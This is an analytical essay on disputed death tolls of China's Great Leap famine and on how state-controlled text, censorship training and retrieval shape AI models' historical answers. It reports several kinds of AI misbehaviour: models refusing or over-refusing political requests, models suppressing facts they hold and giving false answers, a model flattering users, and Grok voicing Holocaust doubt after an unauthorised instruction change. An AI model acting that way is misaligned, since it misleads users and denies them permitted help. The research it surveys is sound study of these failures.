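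Some of this is sound. Li Ruojian, a population researcher at Sun Yat-sen University, describes the same problem in *大躍進與困難時期非正常死亡原因分析* ("An analysis of the causes of abnormal deaths in the Great Leap Forward and the hard years", 2002). He estimates that about ten million people were on the move at the peak, and some were not registered where they were living. But migration could also hide deaths. The population of Xichang county, in Sichuan, fell by only 4,825 between 1958 and 1961. After allowing for the tens of thousands of people sent there from elsewhere, Li found that its farming population had fallen by 46,000.

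### The replies, and a test of the argument

Yang asked what the unregistered millions had eaten, since people needed ration coupons and had to register to get them. Sun replied that this was true in the cities, but that villagers received grain from their production team in return for work. His answer is reasonable for people who returned to a family home, though it assumes that the team had grain to share.

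Sun also rejected Cao Shuji's estimate of 32.5 million deaths, and Cao confronted him at a meeting in November 2013. Jia and Zhu quote Cao as saying that the police would not have made such errors, because they froze the registers at the end of each year, and that Sun was doing mathematics, not history. Yang also complained that Sun had not named any place where migrants went unregistered.

Sun's best local evidence is from Shandong province, where a 1959 check found 1.52 million surplus people on the registers. Cao said this figure had no source, but Sun cites the provincial gazetteer for it in his 2016 article. The gazetteer only partly supports him, though. It states that communes, mines, offices and schools had exaggerated their numbers to get more grain, which is different from migrants registering twice.

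Sun also emphasizes that the anomalous losses of 1960 to 1964 (26.44 million) almost equal the gains in the other years (26.45 million). But the two totals must match if registered births and deaths account for the whole change in population between 1953 and 1982. The match shows that the errors cancelled out over 29 years, whatever caused them.

He also argues that unrecorded deaths cannot explain the losses, because a clerk who failed to record a death also left the dead person in the population total. This is true only until someone corrects the register. Li Ruojian describes a 1961 check of the towns in Qiannan, a prefecture in Guizhou, which found 13,811 surplus names, 7.9 per cent of the total. People had obtained extra rations partly by leaving the dead on the register. When officials struck off such a name as a false entry, the population total fell without a registered death, as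 in Sun's anomaly.

The totals may not be real counts. Li notes that the fall in 1960 was exactly 10 million, which he takes as a sign that somebody estimated it. Garnaut thinks the annual totals began as growth assumptions in the economic plan, and that officials often falsified them to fit. If so, part of the gap Sun wanted to explain came from planners' figures rather than from people moving.

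The 1964 census is a more direct test. Li reports that census-takers found 8.2 million surplus people on the registers and 2.34 million who were missing from them. Sun's argument requires a further 14.82 million missing people whom the census-takers failed to find. He replies that the census-takers were mainly looking for duplicates, because food was short, and that people without papers are harder to trace. That could explain some omissions, but it seems unlikely to explain so many, since the census-takers did look for missing people and found over two million.

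Sun's thesis can also be tested against data on age. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Basic Statistics on National Population Census* gives the share of people aged 65 and over as 4.41 per cent of 594.35 million in 1953, and 3.56 per cent of 694.58 million in 1964. Their number therefore fell from about 26.2 million to 24.7 million while the whole population grew by 17 per cent. Sun's missing people were mostly workers who had recently moved to the cities, so few would have been over 65. According to Garnaut, the fall was much steeper in badly hit provinces such as Henan, Anhui and Sichuan. Yang Songlin, the independent scholar who pointed this out, had no motive to invent it, since he belonged to the same neo-Maoist circle as Sun and his book defended Sun's thesis.

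The age figures cannot measure the death toll, partly because some generations are larger than others. *Basic Statistics on National Population Census in 1953, 1964, 1982 and 1990*, a table from the same bureau, shows the number of men over 60 and women over 55 rising slightly, from 51.7 million to 54.1 million, but still far more slowly than the population as a whole.

Sun's death toll of 3.66 million depends most heavily on his assumption that 6.75 million of the deaths recorded from 1959 to 1961 had happened before 1959 and were registered late. His article gives no direct evidence for the 6.75 million. Registrars recorded 36.02 million deaths in those three years, and his own figures imply that about 25.6 million were normal, so without the assumption there would be 10.4 million excess deaths. Even that would be too low if registrars missed many famine deaths, and Garnaut notes that Ansley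 Coale found they had missed over a third of all deaths between the 1953 and 1964 censuses.

Local records also contradict Sun's figure. Jia and Zhu report that Hong Zhenkuai, using official gazetteers, counted at least 13 million abnormal deaths in Sichuan, Anhui and Henan alone, more than three times Sun's figure for the whole country. Sun's argument would fail these tests even if he had published it in an independent journal.

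### When agreement is evidence

Aviezer Tucker proposes three conditions for trusting historians who agree, as listed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews: nobody coerces them, there are many of them, and they come from varied backgrounds. In *Historiographic Revision and Revisionism*, Tucker reasons that people with conflicting biases would rarely reach the same conclusion by mistake. Jewish and Gentile, German and British, left-wing and right-wing historians all agree that the Holocaust happened, and the best explanation is that they know it did. Those who deny it are nearly all Nazi sympathisers, so shared bias is a better explanation for their agreement.

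Agreement among free and varied scholars is much more probable if their claim is true than if it is false. If a government would punish anyone who disagreed, they would agree in either case, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A coerced consensus may still be correct. Vridar's *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus* (2025) quotes Tucker's advice to follow the scholars' reasoning in such cases.

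Disagreement among free historians is also informative. Tucker (2009), in *Historiographic Opinion*, argues that when it lasts, it usually means they have opinions rather than knowledge. American and French demographers, Chinese government researchers and independent Chinese historians all find that the famine caused at least 15 million excess deaths, but disagree about whether the number was nearer 17 million or 36 million. Their consensus therefore supports a catastrophe on that scale, but not an exact figure.

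It is difficult to judge which scholars are free. It is better to look at what happens to people who dissent than to assume that everyone who agrees with Beijing is coerced and everyone who disagrees is free, which amounts to choosing experts by their conclusions. In China, the evidence from 2013 and 2014 is mixed, since the authorities banned Yang's book but let him publish his reply.

It also helps to ask which conclusion the political pressure favoured. Jia and Zhu worked at a state university and had a government research grant. They wrote that by 2012 scholars agreed there had been a famine with a huge number of abnormal deaths, and they criticised those who had since denied it. Their position gave them little reason to exaggerate, so their statement deserves more weight than the same statement from an exile.

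Liu Zhaokun (2008), in *中國大饑荒時期「非正常人口死亡」研究之綜述與解讀* ("A survey and interpretation of research on abnormal deaths during China's Great Famine"), argues that mainland researchers tend to estimate about 20 million deaths and overseas researchers 30 to 40 million. Politics may well explain part of that gap, but there are exceptions, as mainland journals published Jin Hui's 1993 estimate of at least 40 million and Cao's 2005 findings.

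Public opinion can coerce people too. In April 2012 Lin Zhibo, who ran the *People's Daily* office in Gansu, wrote online that talk of tens of millions of famine deaths was a slander against Mao. After heavy criticism, he apologised the next day. An apology made that quickly is weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

Even free and varied scholars can all be wrong if they depend on one controlled record. Most foreign specialists trusted the 1939 Soviet census until the archives opened, though nobody had forced them to. An AI applying Tucker's conditions should therefore also check whether the scholars had independent evidence.

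### Pressures on scholars elsewhere

Scholars outside the accused state have their own loyalties. During the Cold War, they had reasons to prefer a high or low estimate of the number of prisoners in Stalin's camps, depending on whether they opposed communism or sympathised with it. Naum Jasny's low estimate made him unpopular, but nobody suppressed it, so later researchers could compare it with the archives.

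Foreign historians of China need visas and archive permits. A government can influence research by refusing these, without making anyone write a falsehood. Suppose ten foreign historians study a subject and the government refuses visas to the four harshest critics. The other six may sincerely agree about what the files show, but the refusals helped to produce that agreement.

Publishers add a different pressure, because a record death toll attracts more attention than a cautious one. Frank Dikötter's figure of 45 million therefore deserves close scrutiny, and Cormac Ó Gráda found real weaknesses in it. As with Sun, an AI should discount the estimate for those weaknesses, not for whatever helped to sell the book.

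In November 2012 the American journalist Ian Johnson discussed *Mao's Great Famine* in *The New York Review of Books*, and he and Dikötter then argued there about access to the archives. Dikötter objected that Johnson had portrayed Yang as a lone hero who used his party rank to get into secret archives. He called this a "self-serving myth" that discouraged younger researchers. He said the archives had been open for more than a decade to anyone with a good reason to visit, including foreigners like him, and that half a dozen students and historians might be reading in one on any day. Johnson replied that Dikötter had wrongly accused Yang of plagiarising material from the internet and had not properly credited Yang as the first to use various sources.

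Both descriptions of the archives may be partly right, because access differed between provinces and over time. Yang had to hide his purpose, and officials in Guizhou still blocked him. A new researcher can no longer visit the archives to check which is right, because they soon began to close this material again. The quarrel over credit also matters for the evidence, because two historians who quote the same file are not independent sources.

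### Telling revisionism from denial

The word "revisionist" is a poor guide to whether a historian is right, because writers use it in different senses. *All History Is Revisionist History*, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, traces the practice of challenging earlier accounts back to Thucydides. Tucker reserves "revisionist" for writers whose views no new evidence can change, which is closer to what most people call denial. *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province* applies the word to Cao, Yang and Dikötter because they put the famine's death toll above the conventional 30 million.

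An English court had to examine closely how reinterpretation differs from denial. In *Denying the Holocaust* (1993), the American historian Deborah Lipstadt described David Irving, a British writer on the Second World War, as a Holocaust denier who distorted evidence. Irving sued her and her publisher for libel. English law required them to prove that her words were substantially true, so a team led by the historian Richard Evans traced Irving's claims to the documents. In *Irving v Penguin Books and Lipstadt* (2000), Mr Justice Gray compared Irving's work with what an objective historian would have done with the same evidence. He found that Irving had persistently and deliberately misrepresented the evidence, and concluded that no "objective, fair-minded historian" would have serious cause to doubt that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had operated on a large scale.

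In one example, Irving had relied on a copy of a German report that put the dead in the 1945 bombing of Dresden at 202,040. The genuine report gave 20,204, and someone had added a zero. Any historian can be fooled by a forgery, but Irving went back to claiming 100,000 deaths or more after acknowledging the lower figure in a letter to *The Times* in 1966. The judge also noticed that Irving's errors consistently favoured Hitler, which honest mistakes would not have done.

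The legal scholar Wendie Schneider later drew a list of standards from the judgment. Objective historians treat sources with caution, consider evidence against the favoured view, apply the same tests to every account, quote and translate without misleading omissions, and say when they are speculating. These standards concern how historians work, so they apply equally to a scholar with a government fellowship and one with a bestseller.

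Sun's record is mixed. His 2016 article quotes Yang's strongest question, tries to answer it and calls the research preliminary. But Garnaut reports that Sun ignored the main evidence demographers had used, including the fertility surveys. A paper read out for him at the Wuhan conference repeated his list of Yang's ten alleged errors without mentioning Yang's published replies. His claim that migration distorted the registers is ordinary revisionism and partly correct, but he left out most of the evidence when he concluded that the accepted death toll is a rumour, which makes that claim much closer to denial.

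Dikötter's errors deserve the same scrutiny, particularly since most of the ones Ó Gráda identified raise his estimate of the death toll. They are weak calculations and assumptions that other scholars can correct, and none involves a falsified document.

Governments can also misuse labels like "denier." In May 2014 *Annals of the Yellow Emperor* answered the party's charge of "historical nihilism" by arguing that the real nihilists were those who denied basic historical facts. An AI should therefore tell the user what a writer accepts, disputes and leaves out before it calls the writer a denier.

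By that test, Li Shenming went further than Sun when he blamed hostile Western forces for the figure of thirty million, since much of the evidence for it came from China's own statistical bureau. In the same article, he dismissed a figure of thirty million deaths under Stalin. Garnaut notes that Li cited Sun for his claim about the Chinese figure but cited no authority for his claim about the Soviet one.

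## How state-controlled text affects what AI models say

By 2014 the Chinese-language web was full of attacks on the idea of a massive famine, and AI companies collect much of their training text from the web. Such text can affect a model's answers through pretraining, post-training or retrieval. Researchers have studied all three, though they have asked models about present-day politics more often than about history.

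### Pretraining

The fullest evidence comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*). They started with about 730,000 Chinese news articles that they could trace to the state. Newspapers had printed most of these from government scripts, and the rest came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. The researchers then ran six studies, some on commercial models from the American companies OpenAI (GPT) and Anthropic (Claude).

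| Study | What the researchers did | Result | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training collection, for long passages shared with the state articles | 3.1 million documents matched (1.64 per cent) | State text is in a typical training collection |
| 2 | Gave five commercial models the first half of distinctive 20-word phrases from the articles | The models completed 3 to almost 10 per cent of them | These models had probably trained on such text |
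| 3 | Trained Llama 2, a small model from Meta, on additional state-scripted articles | After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time | Cause, in a small model |
| 4 | Asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English | Human raters judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time | A difference between languages, but not its cause |
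| 5 | Repeated the comparison with questions from real users | The Chinese answers were again more favourable | The same, for ordinary use |
| 6 | Compared answers in the main languages of 37 countries with answers in English | Answers in the local language tended to favour the government more where the press was less free | Correlation only |

The documents that matched in the first study, 1.64 per cent, were about 41 times as numerous as those from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The proportion was much higher on political subjects, at between 3 and 24 per cent of documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions.

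Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. Most of the official wording was therefore on pages where a reader would not expect it, and a developer who blocked every official website would still collect most of the copies. Like a thousand newspapers printing one communiqué, these copies are not independent evidence, and they lack even a newspaper's name to show where the text was published.

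Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, studied a different collection and counted pages by website, a method that finds original state media pages but misses copies on other sites. They found that state media supplied only 0.2 per cent of the Chinese text. The two results are compatible, because 12 per cent of 1.64 per cent is also about 0.2 per cent.

State media make up a much larger share of the text in some smaller languages. Li and colleagues put it at 17.8 per cent for Uyghur, 7.8 per cent for Belarusian and 6.8 per cent for Khmer, Cambodia's main language. These figures include independent public broadcasters, but 85 per cent of the Khmer pages came from outlets they class as state-controlled. That class includes the American broadcaster Voice of America, because the database they used reclassified its parent agency in 2025. A "controlled" page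 in Khmer may therefore contradict the Cambodian government. Still, a model that learns Khmer from so little text depends heavily on a few governments' outlets.

State media made up less than one per cent of English-language pages in every year. Within that share, controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. The rise from late 2024 happened mainly because independent broadcasters stopped letting automated programs copy their pages, while controlled outlets mostly continued to allow it. A collection of web pages can therefore become more slanted without any government publishing more.

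State text could be in the training data without changing a model's answers, and only the third study directly tested whether it changes them. Waight and colleagues chose Llama 2 because its training data contained little Chinese and because its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, are public. They continued pretraining separate copies of the model, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: state-scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web pages not matched by topic or date. They then gave each copy the same English-language post-training and compared its answers with the original model's on 144 prompts about China.

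All three sets made the answers more favourable to China's government, so some of the change came from training on more Chinese text. But the scripted news had the largest effect. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model's answer was yes, and it was still yes after training on 64,000 random pages. After training on 64,000 scripted articles instead, the answer was that China was a democracy. The effect was strongest in Chinese but also appeared in Japanese, which shares many written characters with Chinese.

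The figure of almost 80 per cent is the proportion of comparisons in which the retrained model's answer was the more favourable one, and 50 per cent would mean no change. It doesn't measure how large the differences were, and it can't be applied to commercial models, which are trained on state articles mixed with vast amounts of other text. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers warn that documents added last tend to influence a model more.

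The comparison between Chinese and English has a different weakness, because ordinary Chinese writers may think better of the Chinese government than English-speaking writers do, and a model could learn this without reading any propaganda. On questions unrelated to China, the raters chose the Chinese answer only about half the time, which rules out the simpler explanation that the models are more positive about everything in Chinese. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese, which official news coverage explains somewhat better than national pride does.

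The sixth study covered languages with at least 70 per cent of their speakers in one country. Countries with a free press differ from other countries in many ways, including how much their citizens write online, any of which might affect the answers. The researchers later repeated the comparison with newer models, and one of them, Solomon Messing, reports on a personal website, solomonmg, that the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89 across 38 countries. That is a very strong correlation, but other differences between the countries might still explain it.

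The six studies are good evidence that state media affect commercial models through pretraining. They don't show that the models' answers were false, because the raters judged which answer was more favourable to a government, not which was more accurate. Most of the questions were about leaders, institutions and political systems, not past events. The researchers also found no evidence that governments had intended to influence AI models.

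### Post-training

A model can also learn to avoid a subject that its pretraining covered well. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models, four from China and five from the United States, 145 questions about Chinese politics. They based the questions on events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages blocked in China. They generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

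When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were also plainly wrong. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

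Pan and Xu then asked most of the models the same questions in English. If gaps in Chinese-language text were the main reason for the refusals, the language of the question should matter a lot, and American models should also refuse often in Chinese. Models did tend to refuse more in Chinese, so those gaps may have had some effect. But the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. GPT-4o, for example, refused none of the questions in Chinese.

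The developers' own choices better explain most of this gap. Training a model to refuse a subject, or adding a filter, usually affects its answers in every language. Chinese developers have a reason to do this because the law requires them to restrict political content. Weaker technology is a less likely cause, because the gap between Chinese and American models was smaller on 30 questions that were less sensitive.

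The evidence is still not proof, as Pan and Xu acknowledge. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, dates from before China's rules took effect in August 2023, but its academic origins might also explain why it refused less. Developers in different countries also choose different training text. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* gives the example of YandexGPT, which supports only Russian and English and may therefore have learned more from Russian texts than a model that supports many languages. The percentages also do not describe the models people use now, because most of the nine models date from 2023 and the others from 2025.

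Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues found in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) that some Chinese models often gave false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests but occasionally answered correctly. This indicates that the models held facts they had learned to suppress. A refusal or a false answer from such a model is therefore poor evidence about what its training text contained, much as a closed archive is poor evidence about what is in its files.

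A model's answers can depend on which company runs it as well as which company trained it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed from other models' answers in all ten categories, but the answers from a version of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. On sensitive American subjects, neither version stood out. Most of the comparison models were Western, so a difference from them is not necessarily an error. But a test of a model on one company's service may not predict how it will answer on another's.

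Audits of newer models have had mixed results. Messing compared nine recent models and found DeepSeek V4 Pro the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. Some of its English answers included party slogans. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested whether nineteen models would write political claims on request, including criticisms of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. Ten of the models wrote the criticisms of China almost as often as other harmless political claims. Claude Opus 5 wrote the criticisms more often than the other claims, at 83 per cent compared with 70 per cent.

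Chinese models may also be moving from refusing questions to reframing the answers, a shift that *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes in models that can interpret images. Without a refusal to alert them that something is missing, users who get a fluent answer in the government's terms may not know to look elsewhere.

Noels and colleagues (2025) distinguish hard censorship, which means refusals, error messages and stock denials, from soft censorship, which means leaving out or playing down important facts. They asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models, in the six official languages of the United Nations, about political figures. They found some censorship in models from all three groups, mostly suited to the developer's domestic audience.

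Western models can also treat governments unequally. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models to write flyers and poems criticising leaders and governments. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Board reports that the models refused 34 per cent of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14 per cent of requests about freer countries. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where such criticism is legal.

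Models differ widely, which the averages do not show. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast did not refuse any of the requests.

The Oversight Board could not determine the cause. The models might have learned the pattern from their training text, or their developers might have made them cautious about putting users in danger. The models' own explanations don't show which is right, because some cited a general policy against criticising named leaders but then criticised leaders of freer countries. The test also provides little evidence about how models describe history, because a model that refuses to write a flyer against Xi might still describe the Great Leap famine accurately.

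### Retrieval

A model that searches the web often finds documents that disagree. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied how 13 models with public weights choose between them. They wrote 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or thing, such as a date of birth. The models could not already know the answer, so the researchers could see how much naming a source changed their choices.

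The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But when a government agency's table appeared once and a social media user's appeared twice, the models switched to the user's version, even though both copies came from the same person. Repetition changed their preferences by about 30 percentage points on average.

In another version, a single table carried the names of two social media users who agreed. This changed the models' preferences by only about 6 points. A historian would instead give more weight to a second witness than to a second copy, because only the witness can add evidence. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Schuster and colleagues then gave one small model extra training, which, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect by up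 to 79 per cent.

Favouring official sources and favouring repetition are both risky when a government controls the record. The first helps a government that has been accused of a crime, and the second helps whoever can publish the most copies, which may be the same government. But trusting an official source can be reasonable, as when a civil registry gives someone's date of birth, and the experiment did not test whether models trust a government less when it has a stake in the answer. The models also had to choose between fixed answers in English, so they might behave differently when writing a full reply.

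Li and colleagues ran a more realistic test, using articles from actual state media. They asked four models 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, in several languages, and let the models retrieve news articles before answering. Articles from one country's state media moved the answers towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with articles in English, which governments publish largely for foreigners.

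When the models could draw on state media from every country claiming a territory, their answers became more consistent across languages but agreed less often with the answer key, which came from Wikipedia. This result needs some care because such a key favours models that retrieve Wikipedia, and because the models were older ones, including GPT-4o. Even so, the experiment shows a limit to collecting sources from all sides. The official claims of two governments give a model both positions, but they may not include any independent evidence about which is right.

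Models can also give too much weight to evidence that looks rigorous. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the percentage of customers a firm had kept. In some trials, one source supported its estimate with impossible statistics, like a margin of error far too narrow for a sample of 2,400.

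All six models nearly always identified the impossible margin when they reviewed that claim by itself. But in the discussion, impossible statistics still increased the source's influence about 74 per cent as much as valid statistics did. Sometimes a model flagged the figures as suspicious but relied on them anyway. When instructed to check the statistics, some models gave less weight to the impossible figures, but they also gave less weight to valid ones.

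In 1958, Chinese communes claimed record yields that were similarly precise and impossible. A model might reject one of these claims if asked about it directly, but the claim could still influence its summary of several harvest reports. Nobody has shown that this happens, since Pradhan and Goley tested figures about business and public health. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that a model combining several sources will use everything it knows about each one.

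### How models answer questions about history

In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) tested five AI models on HistoricalMisinfo, their dataset of 500 contested historical events from 45 countries and regions. For each event, they wrote a factual account and a revisionist one based on distortions that governments or political movements had promoted. They then asked the models to write about the event in eleven formats, including a plain answer, a textbook chapter, a museum label and a social media post. Three other models judged whether each answer was closer to the factual account.

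With neutral prompts, the share of answers that failed this test ranged from 10.6 per cent for Grok-3-mini to 31.6 per cent for Mistral-7B. Very few answers presented the revisionist account as the truth. The judges put 4.2 per cent of Mistral-7B's failures in that category, or roughly one in 75 of all its answers. GPT-4.1-mini did so in about one answer in a thousand.

Models most often failed by leaving out or softening the worst facts, which accounted for more than half of GPT-4.1-mini's failures. Ortu and colleagues give the example of calling a state-caused famine "agricultural difficulties", which is close to the Chinese Communist Party's phrase, "three years of difficulties". Grok-3-mini was more prone to false balance, treating the two accounts as equally valid in 45 per cent of its failures.

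The format made a large difference. Models did worst on social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, and best on fact checks, structured data records and textbook chapters. Short or ceremonial texts leave less room for unpleasant details. The debate results are harder to interpret because a debate prompt can ask for both sides and the judges could then mark a balanced reply as a failure.

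Some failures had little to do with any state's version of events. When the researchers asked for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957, one model invented a burst dam. They meant the explosion of a nuclear waste tank near Kyshtym, in the Urals, which the Soviet government had hidden. The prompt did not name the accident, so the model may have guessed. Secrecy could have contributed by reducing the amount written about the explosion, but a single response is not enough evidence to show that.

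The percentages are rough. No professional historians chose the events or wrote the two accounts, and the models were medium-sized and are no longer current. Seven countries supply 84 per cent of the events, and Iran's failure rate, the highest of any country, is based on a single event. The AI judges agreed with each other about 78 per cent of the time. When five people rated a sample of 30 answers, the AI judges' majority verdict matched the human majority in 86 per cent of cases. These results reasonably support the main pattern, but not small differences between models or countries.

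When Ortu and colleagues explicitly asked the models for the revisionist account, for example in a post defending a country against "false accusations", the failure rates rose to between 80.7 and 96.9 per cent. The models were following instructions, so these rates don't measure how often they would give the same account to someone who asked what happened. A novelist or a teacher might have a good reason to want such a text. But if the post is put online, readers will not see the request that produced it, and another company may collect it as training text.

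The language of a question can also change which facts a model includes. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models (five Chinese, five American and one European) about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in twelve languages. They collected almost 76,000 answers in June 2026.

Alexander Popov, whom Russia honours as the inventor of radio, appeared in 85 per cent of answers to questions in Russian, but in only about half of those in other languages. His Italian rival, Guglielmo Marconi, appeared in nearly all answers in every language. Across all the disputes, the odds that the model would name a claimant were about 80 per cent higher when the question was in the language associated with that person. Most answers mentioned more than one claimant or acknowledged a dispute, and only 4.6 per cent gave a single name as settled fact.

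Governments may have contributed to this pattern. The Soviet Union promoted Popov with an official campaign and an annual holiday, and the effect of language was larger for claimants whose countries commemorated them more. But Guey and colleagues did not measure control of the press, and people also write about their national heroes without being told to.

The answer in the local language is not always the more distorted one. Asking in Chinese made models more likely to mention Bi Sheng, who printed with movable type in China about four centuries before Johannes Gutenberg did in Germany. An English answer that names only Gutenberg is less complete, though the omission did not require censorship.

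## Rules that developers and governments have set for AI

A developer can train a model to name an atrocity plainly or to change the subject. Some AI companies publish the rules they try to train into their models. Governments have set rules too, and some governments punish people for contradicting the official account of the past.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec and revises them every few months. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI tells the model to take an objective point of view by default (OpenAI, 2025). On factual questions, the model should rely on evidence from reliable sources. Where there are several views, it should give them attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". It should avoid "false neutrality" when there is no valid opposing view.

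In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. The approved answer describes the protests and massacre of 1989 and China's suppression of discussion about them. OpenAI marks as wrong both a refusal and a pleasant history of the square that leaves out 1989.

Under these rules, a model asked about China's famine should state that it killed millions of people, and give little space to Sun Jingxian's figure of 3.66 million. But where a government controls publishing, its account may be the most widely accepted even when the evidence for it is weak. The rule does not specify whose acceptance counts, or how to judge a source that is both the best informed and the accused.

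OpenAI ranks the instructions its models follow, and objectivity is a default that a company building a product on a model can explicitly override. In one example, a company instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know this. A company can override the rule against lying in the same way. A state broadcaster could therefore build a history app that gives only its government's version, and the model would generally have to comply. OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception, but OpenAI would have to notice the deception to enforce them.

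OpenAI makes stronger promises about its own product, ChatGPT. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats a commitment never to use the company's hidden instructions to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. The 2025 Spec also says that adapting ChatGPT to a particular country may override only the lowest-ranked rules, except to comply with the law. The rule that no topic is off limits is one of these, so this limit would not stop ChatGPT from refusing to discuss Tiananmen in some countries, though OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes it makes because of local laws.

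The Spec has changed twice since the summer of 2026. In August, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). A direct answer to "Why did foreigners invent the famine?", for example, would accept the denial that the famine happened. On 29 October, the company reorganised the document around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Objectivity is still a strong default, and the model should not drop it based on a guess about the user's preferences (林, 2026, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, "OpenAI updates its code of conduct for GPT models").

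In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October text with the previous version and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't help with difficult cases. Similarly, the older Tiananmen example teaches a model not to dodge the question but doesn't show how to answer someone who then asks how many people died.

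OpenAI enforces the Spec itself, mainly through training and testing. In its tests, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. Those models are no longer OpenAI's newest, and an overall score shows little about how a model handles disputed history. *SpecEval* (2025), which tested models against their developers' published rules, points to significant gaps between the rules and the models' behavior. For example, an April 2025 update made one OpenAI model flatter users excessively, which the Spec prohibited.

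### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses it directly in training, including to produce training data and rank responses. The constitution addresses official claims more directly than OpenAI's rule on objectivity does. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence and reasoning, even when official scientific or government bodies disagree.

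Anthropic wants Claude to be even-handed by default on contested political subjects, which includes using neutral terms and giving balanced information. Anthropic also says that even-handedness does not justify false balance, and that Claude should generally state facts plainly when the evidence is clear.

Claude may therefore contradict a government that denies an atrocity. It is harder to decide whether the evidence is clear when the government holds most of it, and the constitution gives no specific method for doing so. A model could also misuse the permission to disagree with official bodies, for example by dismissing China's censuses because the government conducted them.

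Companies that build products on Claude can restrict the subjects it discusses, but they may not use it to deceive users against their interests. Claude should also tell users when it can't help with something, even if it can't explain why. A state publisher could therefore have Claude decline to discuss the famine, but could not have it tell readers that nobody starved. As with the Spec, the company that wrote these rules also enforces them.

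Google's guidelines for its Gemini app forbid factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. A false statement about a famine more than sixty years ago would rarely cause such harm. On political subjects, Google generally wants Gemini to present several points of view, which leaves open when a view is too weak to include.

xAI has published some of the standing instructions that its model, Grok, receives before a conversation. It began doing so in May 2025, after an unauthorised change had led Grok to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. That month Grok also expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed six million Jews, on the grounds that people can manipulate numbers for political ends. xAI blamed the same change. The instructions it then published told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream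 authority or media. That could help a model question a government's denial, but it could just as easily lead the model to doubt well-supported history, because the instruction does not explain what evidence should settle the matter.

### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that damages the national image or incites people to subvert the state. They must also try to make their training data more truthful and objective, and their models' answers more accurate.

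The measures name no historical events, but other laws restrict what people can publish about the past. Since March 2021, China's criminal code has allowed up to three years in prison for slandering "heroes and martyrs". That May, a court in Nanjing sentenced the blogger Qiu Ziming to eight months in prison after he questioned the official count of four Chinese soldiers killed in a 2020 border clash with India. The case concerned a person's posts, not a chatbot's answers, but it shows developers the risk of doubting an official death toll.

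In China, a company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Under technical guidance from February 2024, the company prepares at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. When tested on samples from these lists, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first group and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, national image, history, and heroes and martyrs, among other topics.

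So a model that refused every question about Chinese history would fail. It has to answer some of them without breaking the content rules, so developers have a reason to train models to answer in approved terms. This may help explain why some Chinese models have moved from refusing questions to reframing the answers.

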